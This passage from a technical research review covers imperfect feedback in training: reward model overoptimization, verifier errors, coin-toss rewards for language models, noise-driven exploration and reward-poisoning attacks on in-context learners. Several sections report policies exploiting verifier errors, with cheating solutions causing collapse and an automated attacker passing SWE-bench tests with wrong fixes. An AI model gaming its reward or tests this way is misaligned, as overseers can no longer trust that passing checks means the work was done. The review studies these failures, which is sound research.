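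Here α describes how much the policy gains early on, and β how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. The formula gives a peak at *d*\* = e^(α/β − 1), where the true reward is β*d*\*. At 2.7 times that distance, the formula gives a true reward of zero again. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and were higher.

Independent random noise can't easily explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy is the true reward plus noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward still adds half a point of true reward on average. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better in the training data, and the reward model may continue to favour length after extra length has stopped helping.

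*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, so the problem persists without a separate reward model. It is less clear how much later the peak would come with more preference data. More data improved the true reward, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for this effect.

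One remedy is to periodically collect new feedback on the policy's current answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the training into *k* equal stages, each with a new reward model, would add β*d* ln *k* to the true reward. With two stages, the reward at the original peak would be 69% higher. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances from each stage can be added together. They didn't test it.

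### Structure and rate

From their 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of verifier errors matters more than how often they occur. The contrast between random errors at a 50% rate and errors that reward a single word supports this, as does the small effect of weak unit tests. Their conclusion also explains how two seemingly contradictory papers can both be right, since *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* studied random flips, while Zhu and Kang studied wrong answers that matched the model's own mistakes. Within one kind of error, the rate still matters. The loss from wrong answer keys grew with their share, and rewarding the word "python" was harmless when the word earned the reward only half the time.

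The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks were mathematical, and several central results come from a single run or a single pair of policy and judge. The reliance on Qwen is a particular concern because the policy determines whether an exploitable error gets exploited. In the study with cheating solutions, both models that collapsed were Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all.

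Some Qwen models had probably also seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and Kang used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their tests included two sets of competition problems that appeared after its last update.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. For agents that work on long software tasks, they found audits but no training experiments. In one audit, which sampled problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests for 28.5% of the problems sampled. No one has tested whether a policy would discover such solutions during training.

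## Can noise in the feedback help learning?

Noise can help a learner explore if the designer controls it and its influence fades as evidence accumulates. Fresh random errors in labels can also steer a model towards less extreme solutions, but there is no good evidence that reward noise does this for a policy. Completely random rewards have raised some language models' mathematics scores by more than 20 points, mostly by bringing out abilities the models already had.

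### Random pseudo-rewards in bandits

The simplest setting for studying exploration is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average it doesn't know. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 on 80% of pulls, arm B does so on 50%, and both otherwise give 0. If the first two pulls of A fail, which happens 4% of the time, A's average is 0. Once B succeeds, its average stays above 0, so a learner that always picks the arm with the higher average so far never tries A again.

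Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, solve this problem by adding made-up rewards to each arm's record. After trying every arm once, their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. For each past pull of an arm, flip *a* fair coins and count each head as a reward of 1 and each tail as 0.
2. Average these pseudo-rewards with the arm's real rewards.
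3. Pull the arm with the highest average.
4. Add the real reward to that arm's record and discard all the coin flips.

Suppose *a* is 3 and B has paid out in 5 of 10 pulls. A's record then contains 2 real failures and 6 coin flips, and B's contains 10 real results and 30 coin flips. If 5 of A's flips and 15 of B's land heads, A averages 5/8 = 0.625 and B averages 20/40 = 0.5, so the learner pulls A. A has the higher average about 21% of the time. The learner therefore soon returns to A, and new real rewards start to correct its record.

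The coin flips don't change which arm scores highest in the long run, because they average one half for every arm. An arm with a true average of μ has an expected score of (μ + *a*/2)/(*a* + 1), which is 0.575 for A and 0.5 for B. The flips also affect an arm's score less as it gets more pulls. The standard deviation they cause falls from 0.15 after 2 pulls to 0.015 after 200.

The usual measure of success is regret, the total reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. Kveton and colleagues proved that if *a* is above 2, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In tests with 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, *a* = 1.1 was enough for the algorithm to rival Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one. At *a* = 0.5, however, regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds when rewards were either 0 or 1, because there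 was too little noise to make the algorithm retry arms whose early rewards were low by chance.

### Randomised value functions

In tasks with several steps, choosing each action at random is an inefficient way to explore. The earlier task of 20 binary choices is like a corridor with a reward only at the far end. Random moves reach that reward about once in a million attempts.

Russo (2019), in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, studies a method that randomises the estimated rewards instead of the actions. Before each attempt, it adds Gaussian noise to its estimate of the reward for every action in every state. The noise has a mean of zero and a variance of

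$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{n+1}$$

where *n* is the number of times the learner has tried that action there. The learner works out the best plan for these noisy estimates and follows it for the whole attempt. If a large random bonus falls on an untried action far down the corridor, the plan leads straight there through the steps the learner already knows.

Russo proves that over *K* attempts, regret is at most of the order

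$$H^3 S^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}$$

for a task with *H* steps, *S* states and *A* actions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The average loss per attempt therefore falls towards zero, and the number of attempts required grows only polynomially with the size of the task. With random actions, it can grow exponentially.

The proof uses a lot of noise. For 20 steps, 20 states and 2 actions, its formula for β gives noise with a standard deviation of about 770 in the first attempt, although no single reward exceeds 1. Russo notes that other algorithms have better bounds and expects that a factor of *S* could be removed from this bound. The guarantee is also only useful when there are few distinct states, which isn't the case for language models.

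### Perturbed rewards in deep reinforcement learning

Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, apply a similar idea to neural networks. They add Gaussian noise with a mean of zero to every reward during training and reduce its standard deviation linearly:

$$\sigma(t) = \sigma_0\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{t}{\lambda T}\right)$$

Here *T* is the length of training and λ is the fraction of training that includes noise. A λ of 0.3 worked well on all the tasks tested.

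The researchers tested this on nine simulated control tasks, each with a dense and a sparse reward, using PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another standard algorithm. The table shows average returns for some of the tasks. Higher returns are better, but the scales differ between rows.

| Task | SAC | SAC with noise | PPO | PPO with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object, sparse | 11.0 | 48.5 | 0.4 | 45.4 |
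| Handling a block, sparse | 0.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 60.3 |
| Handling a block, dense | 56.0 | 80.0 | 64.6 | 82.0 |
| Running, dense | 291.4 | 583.3 | 297.7 | 487.3 |

In another test, a car received a reward for reaching a hilltop and a penalty for using force. SAC alone learned to avoid the penalty by applying no force, so the car never reached the top. With the noise, SAC found the hilltop. When nearly all rewards are zero, the noise makes some actions look better for a while, so the policy tries them.

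The theory behind this method is weaker than the theory for bandits. Ma and colleagues argue that the noise makes the policy's behaviour more varied, but varied behaviour doesn't guarantee the policy will find the reward. Methods that give a bonus for unfamiliar states usually learned in fewer steps than this one, and one of them performed better by the end of training on most of the sparse tasks, though they require more computation. Ma and colleagues expect their method to do poorly when rewards are extremely rare or tasks are extremely long. Many of the reported spreads are exactly zero, so they probably don't measure variation between training runs.

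The shrinking schedule wouldn't work in standard GRPO. In a group of failed attempts, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would make the rewards slightly unequal, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would scale these differences up to advantages of ordinary size. Shrinking the noise further would barely weaken its effect until its standard deviation approached ε, the small constant added to the denominator.

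In all these methods, the designer generates the noise, which favours no option on average and whose influence fades. Verifier errors usually differ in all three ways, because the trainer can't separate them from the true reward, they may favour particular answers, and they continue until training ends.

### Label noise as a regulariser

Regularisation means discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely or too confidently. Label smoothing does this by making the targets less certain. Instead of "100% cat", for example, the target becomes 90% cat and 10% dog. If the network gives "cat" a probability of *p*, the cross-entropy loss is

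$$-0.9\ln p - 0.1\ln(1-p)$$

This equals the average loss when 10% of the labels flip at random, for any classifier. The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.9 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1, so smoothing penalises extreme confidence while still favouring ranking the right class first. Unlike real flips, smoothing creates no individual wrong labels for the classifier to memorise. These properties don't prove that accuracy on new data will improve.

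Smoothing a reward has no such effect. If a trainer gives a reward of 0.9 for right answers and 0.1 for wrong ones, instead of 1 and 0, GRPO's normalisation removes the change, and the best policy is still to give the right answer every time.

Label noise can also act as a regulariser through stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one or a few examples at a time. Consider a model with two weights, *u* and *v*, whose prediction is their product. Training uses the squared error on a single label. If *r* is the prediction minus the label, one update changes *u* by −η*rv* and *v* by −η*ru*, where η is the learning rate. Squaring and subtracting the new weights gives

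$$u_{\text{new}}^2 - v_{\text{new}}^2 = (1-\eta^2 r^2)\,(u^2 - v^2)$$

With a clean label, *r* reaches zero once the model fits the label, and the weights stop changing. If fresh noise is added to the label at every update, *r* keeps fluctuating and the difference between the squared weights keeps shrinking. For a label of 1, the weights 4 and 0.25 fit exactly, but the noise gradually moves them towards 1 and 1. This makes the prediction less sensitive to small changes in the weights. At 4 and 0.25, changing the smaller weight shifts the prediction by four times the change, while at 1 and 1, changing either weight shifts it by only the change itself.

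The process is slow. With noise of ±1 and a learning rate of 0.01, removing two thirds of the difference takes about 10,000 updates. The noise also has to be redrawn at each update. If a label is wrong but fixed, as errors in a dataset usually are, the weights fit it and the balancing stops.

This derivation is exact for the two-weight model with squared error. It doesn't cover deep networks or cross-entropy, and it shows no gain in accuracy even for the two-weight model, since balanced and unbalanced weights make the same prediction. In a larger model, a preference for less sensitive solutions could improve or worsen predictions on new inputs.

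There is no comparable evidence for rewards. Some noisy runs in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* finished slightly ahead of clean ones, but the revised paper states that these comparisons don't establish that noise improves generalisation or prevents overfitting. On difficult science questions, for instance, the best score was 0.604 with 5% flips and 0.600 without. That gap is equivalent to less than one question out of 198, and each score comes from a single run.

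### Coin-toss rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained language models on mathematics problems with GRPO and decided by coin toss whether to reward each attempt. A verifier that gives rewards at random has a Youden's J of 0, and Rad and colleagues' models barely improved at that value. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4%. The table shows the model's gains in percentage points with four kinds of reward.

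| What earns the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Particular wrong answers | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Training with random rewards mostly improved Llama and OLMo2 models little or made them worse, but it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by more than 15 points. If a new training method raised that model's score by 15 points, it would have helped less than random rewards did. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several model families.

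The starting score also understates what the model could do. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding irrelevant text to the prompt improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning, it should at least beat better prompting, such as including worked examples, which requires no training.

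### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clipping makes random rewards strengthen behavior that is already common in the model. In a typical setting, clipping stops an update from reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a fifth, and from suppressing it once the probability has fallen by a fifth. For a token with a probability of 0.02, these limits are 0.024 and 0.016. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.72 applies. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but clipping limits only the downward pushes, so common tokens become more common.

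Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code while reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Of the answers with code, 60.9% were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Coin-toss training raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain. Other changes must explain the rest, and Shao and colleagues mention less repetition as one example.

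Direct interventions support the link between code and accuracy. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without training, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6. Rewarding any answer that contained "python" also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but caused a collapse in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Code can't be the only factor, because when Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without "python", the format reward stopped helping but the reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500.

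The evidence that clipping is responsible is weaker. Shao and colleagues found no reliable improvement without clipping, but some unclipped runs reached high accuracy by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison with several runs and found instead that performance often improved without clipping and could decline with it.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, which affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Clipping could still have a gradual effect, because with random rewards the unclipped part changes direction from update to update and mostly cancels out, while a consistent bias would accumulate. A bias one seventeenth as large could add up to the same size after about 300 (17²) updates. The training runs are therefore stronger evidence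 against the clipping explanation than this calculation.

Random updates can strengthen a habit even when they aren't biased toward it. In the logistic model behind Rad and colleagues' equation, a coin-toss reward moves *z* up or down, but the average change is zero. In about 61% of runs, a habit that starts in 65% of answers would reach 95% before falling to 5%. This is consistent with unclipped runs ending very differently, but it can't explain a gain that appears in nearly every run.

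### Memorised benchmarks

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably already seen many of the MATH-500 problems, so training with random rewards may have made it more likely to recall known solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on these problems.

Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended, support the same conclusion. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on these questions. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

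Chen and colleagues reject this explanation because random rewards also improved a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions. In one unclipped run, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training became unstable. But they also note that both the underlying Llama model and the stronger model showed signs of having seen MATH-500, so this result can't rule out memorisation.

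In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation. They further trained checkpoints saved at successive points in OLMo-2's original training, and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. The checkpoint from the end of general pretraining initially solved 2.5% of the problems. Its score rose by an average of 79.5 percentage points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random rewards. After 5 billion more tokens of more selective, task-focused data, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

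Memorised answers can't explain an improvement on new problems, though the additional data may have taught the model how to approach such problems. The gain was also unreliable. Most of the average gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across the twelve checkpoints from this later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

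### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. With correct rewards, the successful attempts in a group receive positive advantages. Coin tosses give them an average of zero. For a group of *G* attempts with *n* right, before dividing by the standard deviation, the total advantage that the right attempts lose is on average

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

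In a group of 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when either 14 or two are right. Strong and weak models therefore both lose less than average ones, so the formula doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones. A smaller loss also doesn't explain why a model would improve, since the average push towards right answers is zero in every case.

The experiments give the idea some support. When the training problems were harder, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving, while two stronger models improved early in training. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little in Chen and colleagues' runs, but Shao and colleagues saw it improve, though only after 100 steps.

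Mao and colleagues tested whether the quality of a model's attempts determines how much it gains from training on random rewards. They took the OLMo-2 checkpoints from before and after training on the additional 5 billion tokens, had each write a set of attempts, and assigned random rewards to the attempts. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, with 16 runs per combination. Scores are in percent and gains in percentage points.

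| Attempts written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same attempts and rewards, so the difference must come partly from the model being trained. With the earlier checkpoint's attempts, though, nearly all of the difference came from one run, whose gain of 66.5 points accounts for 4.2 of the average 4.5 points. The comparison using the later checkpoint's attempts is therefore more convincing.

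In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the score of the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, scores in all the runs stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The improvement apparently came from strengthening a general way of responding to mathematics prompts.

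The best run in such an experiment overstates what random rewards achieve by themselves. Picking it out of 32 runs requires knowing the right answers, so the selection provides the kind of feedback that the rewards lacked. The average over all runs is a fairer measure.

### Effects of the noise and effects of what it triggers

The explanations for the coin-toss gains are compatible. A model might have a useful habit because it is strong or because it has seen similar problems, and clipping or chance might then amplify that habit. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so their results don't show how much each factor contributes. A decisive test would train several models with and without clipping, repeat each run many times and use only problems the models haven't seen.

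In bandits and control tasks, noise directly helps the learner by making it try actions it would otherwise have abandoned. Fresh label noise also directly balances the weights. The benefit of coin-toss rewards depends instead on what the model can already do. Models without a useful habit to strengthen gain little, and a suitable prompt can produce much of the same improvement without training.

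## Does training on noisy or sparse feedback prepare a learner for more of it?

Training on noisy feedback can prepare a learner for similar noise later, but in the clearest cases the learner also received the right answers during training. Small models trained this way learned to estimate how noisy a new task was, or to discount tampered rewards. Noise in ordinary pretraining data has shown no comparable benefit, and experiments that begin with sparse rewards have mostly tested other questions.

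A test of preparation needs two stages. In the first, some learners get clean feedback and others get noisy or sparse feedback. In the second, all of them learn a new task from noisy or sparse feedback. If the learners that started with poor feedback do better, exposure has changed how they learn. A good score at the end of the first stage is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the algorithm tolerated poor feedback once. Repeating the second stage with clean feedback shows how much, if at all, the earlier exposure hurts learning under good conditions.

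### A learning rate tuned to noise

As an illustration, consider a learner that tracks a drifting quantity, such as the average waiting time at a clinic. At each step the quantity changes by a random amount with a variance of 1, and the learner receives a reading *y* with a random error of variance *R*. It moves its estimate *m* towards the reading by a fixed fraction *k*, the learning rate:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + k\,(y - m)$$

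A rate near 1 follows each reading closely, while a rate near 0 averages over many readings. In the long run, the variance of the estimate's error is

$$V = \frac{(1-k)^2 + k^2 R}{k(2-k)}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from drift that the estimate hasn't caught up with, and the second from noise it has absorbed. The table gives *V* for learners tuned to different conditions.

| Learner | Rate | Error variance, *R* = 0.01 | Error variance, *R* = 100 |
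|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to clean readings | 0.99 | 0.01 | 98 |
| Tuned to noisy readings | 0.095 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Tuned to an equal mix | 0.13 | 3.1 | 10.1 |
| Adjusts its rate to *R* | 0.99 or 0.095 | 0.01 | 9.5 |

Tuning fits a learner to its conditions but doesn't make it better in general. The noise-tuned learner has a much lower worst-case error than the clean-tuned one, 9.5 against 98, but it does worse when the readings are clean. Which learner does worse outside its own setting depends on the measure. The noise-tuned learner's error on clean readings is 4.5 above the best possible, while the clean-tuned learner's error on noisy readings is 88.5 above it. As a ratio, however, the noise-tuned learner's error is about 450 times the best possible, and the clean-tuned learner's is 10 times.

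Exposure alone does not help a learner with a fixed rate of 0.99, whose error variance stays at 98 however many noisy readings it receives. Either the designer has to change the rate, or the learner needs a way to change it. The readings contain the necessary information, since successive readings typically differ by about 1 in the clean setting and about 14 in the noisy one.

Real networks show a similar trade-off. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback–truth gap* (Schonfeld and Wisnia, 2026) tested an architecture that limits how closely a network can fit its labels. The architecture improved accuracy on 93% of 30 datasets when 40% of labels were wrong, but gave no reliable advantage when the labels were clean.

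### Inferring the noise level from examples

Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. In one form, in-context learning, the model's weights stay fixed during a new task, and the model infers the rule from examples in its input. Training shapes how the model does this, so exposure to noise during training can change how it learns.

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, trained simplified versions of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, on small regression problems. Each problem had 20 examples of ten input numbers paired with an output, which was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The noise level was constant within a problem but varied between problems. The model had to predict the output for a new input without being given the weights or the noise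 level.

The best estimate of the weights shrinks towards zero as the noise increases. For *n* examples and noise with a standard deviation of σ, the right factor is roughly

$$\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}$$

With 20 examples, this is 0.95 for σ = 1, 0.69 for σ = 3 and 0.44 for σ = 5.

The models learned to adjust in this way. One mechanism shrinks the prediction when the outputs in the examples are large, which is a sign of noise. Another takes smaller steps when the examples fit the estimated rule poorly. Models with at least five layers matched or beat a standard statistical method that estimates the noise from the examples, even after Vladymyrov and colleagues tuned that method to each range of noise. These results come from the best of five training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

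A model without these mechanisms behaved as if every problem had the same noise level, like the learner with a rate of 0.13 in the table. Varied training therefore isn't enough if the model can't adjust to the noise level. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a single transformer can be close to optimal at each of several noise levels, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find such a transformer.

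The adjustment can also fail at noise levels that the training left out. When Vladymyrov and colleagues trained only on problems with σ = 1 or σ = 3, the most flexible model fitted those two levels more closely than a simpler one, with lower error there but higher error at other levels. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) found a similar limit for inputs, though it didn't vary the noise. Models that had learned linear functions on inputs between 0 and 1 failed as the inputs moved outside that range.

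Training on noisy feedback sometimes leaves the learned procedure largely unchanged. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) trained an in-context classifier on examples with 30% of the labels flipped at random. The main structure of its weights closely matched that of a classifier trained on clean labels. The procedure learned from clean labels already combines evidence from many examples, so it may have needed little change to cope with random flips.

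### Practice against corrupted rewards

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) comes closest to a two-stage test in reinforcement learning. It starts with a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which reads a record of its past actions and rewards in a new task and predicts the best action. False rewards in that record can mislead the DPT even though its weights no longer change.

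The researchers gave the model practice on bandit tasks with five arms and 500 pulls each. The practice repeated three steps for 20 rounds:

1. The model plays 200 tasks. In each, an attacker alters the rewards on 40% of the pulls by adding or subtracting an amount that depends on the arm. A penalty discourages large changes.
2. Each attacker learns to reduce the true reward that the model earns.
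3. The model learns to name the arm that is truly best, given the corrupted record.

The table shows regret in new tasks, measured in true reward. Lower is better. Thompson sampling is the standard bandit method described earlier, and the trimmed method ignores each arm's highest and lowest rewards.

| Algorithm | Clean rewards | Random corruption | Attacker trained against that algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
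| DPT with practice | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| DPT without practice | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Trimmed method | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

Practice against a trained attacker cut the model's regret under attack by more than half and raised its regret with clean rewards by only 1.5. It gave no protection against random corruption, which shifts each arm's rewards by an arbitrary amount. A trained attacker probably makes bad arms look good and good arms look bad, and the model can learn to undo that pattern, but random shifts have no such pattern to learn.

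Sasnauskas and colleagues also suggest that the model learned which rewards are plausible. The true average of every arm lies between 0 and 1, so an arm that appears to average 2 must have false rewards. This explanation fits another of their experiments, in which two hidden numbers determined the average rewards of all ten arms, so rewards from one arm were evidence about the others. In that experiment, practice reduced regret from about 71 to 2.5 when each version of the model faced attackers aimed at it.

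The type of noise during practice mattered. Against attackers aimed at the ordinary DPT, regret was about 60 without practice, 40 after practice with random corruption and 24 after practice with trained attackers. When rewards were clean, practice with random corruption also raised regret more than practice with trained attackers did, to 20.6. Random corruption apparently teaches the learner to rely less on all rewards.

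The protection extended to stronger attacks of the same kind. A model trained against attackers with a budget of 1 had a regret of 34.9 when the budget was 5, compared with 58.7 for the ordinary DPT. But the protection mostly disappeared against attackers that could respond to the model's actions during the task. Regret was then 88.1 with the training and 97.9 without it, a difference well within the statistical error. Training against these adaptive attackers reduced regret against them to 37.1, but raised regret with clean rewards to 21.3. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise notes that many meta-learners perform poorly outside the range of tasks they were trained on.

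In all this training, the rewards in the record were false, but the target was always the truly best arm. Replacing 30% of those targets with the second-best arm raised regret to 41.2 under attack and 25.9 with clean rewards. The model thus learned to handle corruption from corrupted rewards in the record, but errors in the targets only made it worse. The kind of error in the targets also matters. Vladymyrov and colleagues point out that independent random noise in their targets would add only a constant to the loss, whereas the second-best arm is a consistent mistake. A developer could get accurate targets from a simulator or a small set of audited tasks, but not from a live system whose only feedback is the corrupted signal.

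Sasnauskas and colleagues repeated the experiment with sparse rewards, on a grid of 25 cells with one goal worth 1 and another worth 2. Under attackers aimed at the ordinary DPT, practice with corrupted rewards raised the average reward per attempt from 143.5 to 267.5. With clean rewards, it lowered the average by 13%, from 306.8 to 267.4. Both versions had already trained on this sparse task, so the differences between them reflect practice with corruption rather than with sparsity.

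### Noise in pretraining data

Most models are exposed to noise through errors in their pretraining data rather than through such careful training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, measured how these errors affect later tasks. They pretrained image networks on ImageNet with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped, and on captioned photographs with the same shares of captions swapped. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features, the numbers it computes to describe an image.

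On 14 tasks where the new training and test images were of the same kind, 5% or 10% noise in pretraining slightly improved average accuracy, and more noise reduced it. When the test images were of a different kind, for example sketches instead of photographs, accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, starting at 5%.

Chen and colleagues link both effects to how the features vary. With more noise, the features varied in more directions, and the strongest direction accounted for a smaller share of the variation. The extra directions may at first help a classifier separate classes, until they mainly encode the noise. Transfer to unfamiliar images was poorer when the strongest direction accounted for less of the variation. These are correlations across a few noise levels, so they don't establish the cause.

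*Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by largely the same team, found the same pattern with a larger network and more captioned images. The differences shrank when the researchers also adjusted the pretrained weights, and were no longer prominent for the smaller network when they adjusted all of its weights. Some benefits were tiny, such as the rise in object detection score from 38.5 to 38.6 with one method and from 38.3 to 38.4 with another. Noise also hurt the original task throughout, lowering ImageNet accuracy from 80.0% to 79.2% with 5% noise and to 73.1% with 30%. The teams repeated the later classifier training three times, but this doesn't measure how much pretrained networks differ by chance.

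The main comparisons in these experiments didn't add noise to the later labels, so they test how useful the features are, not whether training on noise prepares a network for more of it. A network could have useful features and still memorise wrong labels as easily as any other network.

Sasnauskas and colleagues cite a more direct result from Cheng and colleagues, who found that training a transformer on noisy labels made its in-context learning more resistant to the same kind of noise. This agrees with the regression experiments, where the noise was also in the examples the model had to interpret.

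Noise in pretraining may have little effect on how a model later learns from rewards. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) pretrained models on synthetic problems with short and long written solutions, and flipped some of the final answers. The flips changed the models' accuracy at the start of reinforcement learning, but did not significantly change the number of samples it then needed. Noise on every token was worse for the long solutions because errors accumulate. With a 5% chance of error per token, a 20-token solution is error-free only 36% of the time.

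### Practice on structured data

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, separated exposure to noise from another kind of preparation. They gave a language model a short first stage of training on artificial sequences. Then they trained it on web text in which random tokens replaced some of the sequences. The first stage used one of three sources:

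- random tokens, which have no structure;
- interleaved strings of matching brackets, which follow a strict rule;
- the output of 1,000 small recurrent networks with random, fixed weights, which looks like noise but contains patterns over time.

Random tokens hardly helped, although they were the same kind of noise as in the later data. The brackets helped modestly. The recurrent networks helped most, and their advantage grew as the web text got noisier. In this experiment, the benefit came from practice at finding structure rather than from familiarity with noise.

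After a structured first stage of 65 million tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters matched the final loss of ordinary training with up to 49% less web text. An equally long first stage on clean web text gave only marginal gains, so additional training doesn't explain the result. The structured stage also lowered the loss when the web text contained no added noise, so some of its benefit wasn't resistance to noise.

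Guo and colleagues looked for the source of the resistance in the model's attention, which determines how much each token influences the processing of others. Ordinary models learned to use random tokens to predict other random tokens, which is useless. Models first trained on the recurrent networks' output gradually reduced their attention between random tokens during the noisy training. The first stage seems to have changed how these models learned from the noisy text, since they did not ignore noise at the start.

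The language model benefited only when the sequences had varied, learnable structure. Sequences from one or ten recurrent networks helped little, but gains appeared with about 100. Sequences from much more complex networks gave almost no benefit, probably because the language model couldn't learn their patterns. Imitations that matched only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples also failed to help, so longer patterns must matter.

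Szczecina and colleagues' image networks fit this account. After practice on unlabelled images, they were also better at detecting which labels were wrong. The random text in the language experiment was mild noise, as in Ru and colleagues' work. Guo and colleagues also found a larger gain on a naturally noisier part of a web collection than on a cleaner part, but the noisier part consisted of uninformative fragments.

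### Sparse rewards before dense ones

Starting with sparse rewards might force a learner to explore widely before denser rewards narrow its behaviour. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this order in *From Sparse to Dense*, using simulated control tasks and mazes with at least six trials per setting. The dense phase added rewards for approaching the goal, in a potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The researchers switched to dense rewards after about one twelfth, one sixth or one quarter of training. The table shows average performance in four of the tasks, on scales that differ between rows.

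| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Switch at 1/12 | Switch at 1/6 | Switch at 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7 | 63.4 | 168.9 |
| Moving a cart with a pole | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 14.6 | 5.3 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0.0 | 64.2 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 94.2 |
| Finding a goal in a playroom | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0 | 21.9 | 25.8 |

The best of the three switching times beat both constant rewards in every task. But picking the best of three after seeing the results favours the method, and the best time differed between tasks. On the robot arm, the two earlier switches did no better than dense rewards alone. Some scores also had a very wide spread, reported as 160.6 for the spacecraft score of 63.4 and 11.0 for the cart's best score of 14.6. The evidence is most consistent in the playroom, where all three switching times helped.

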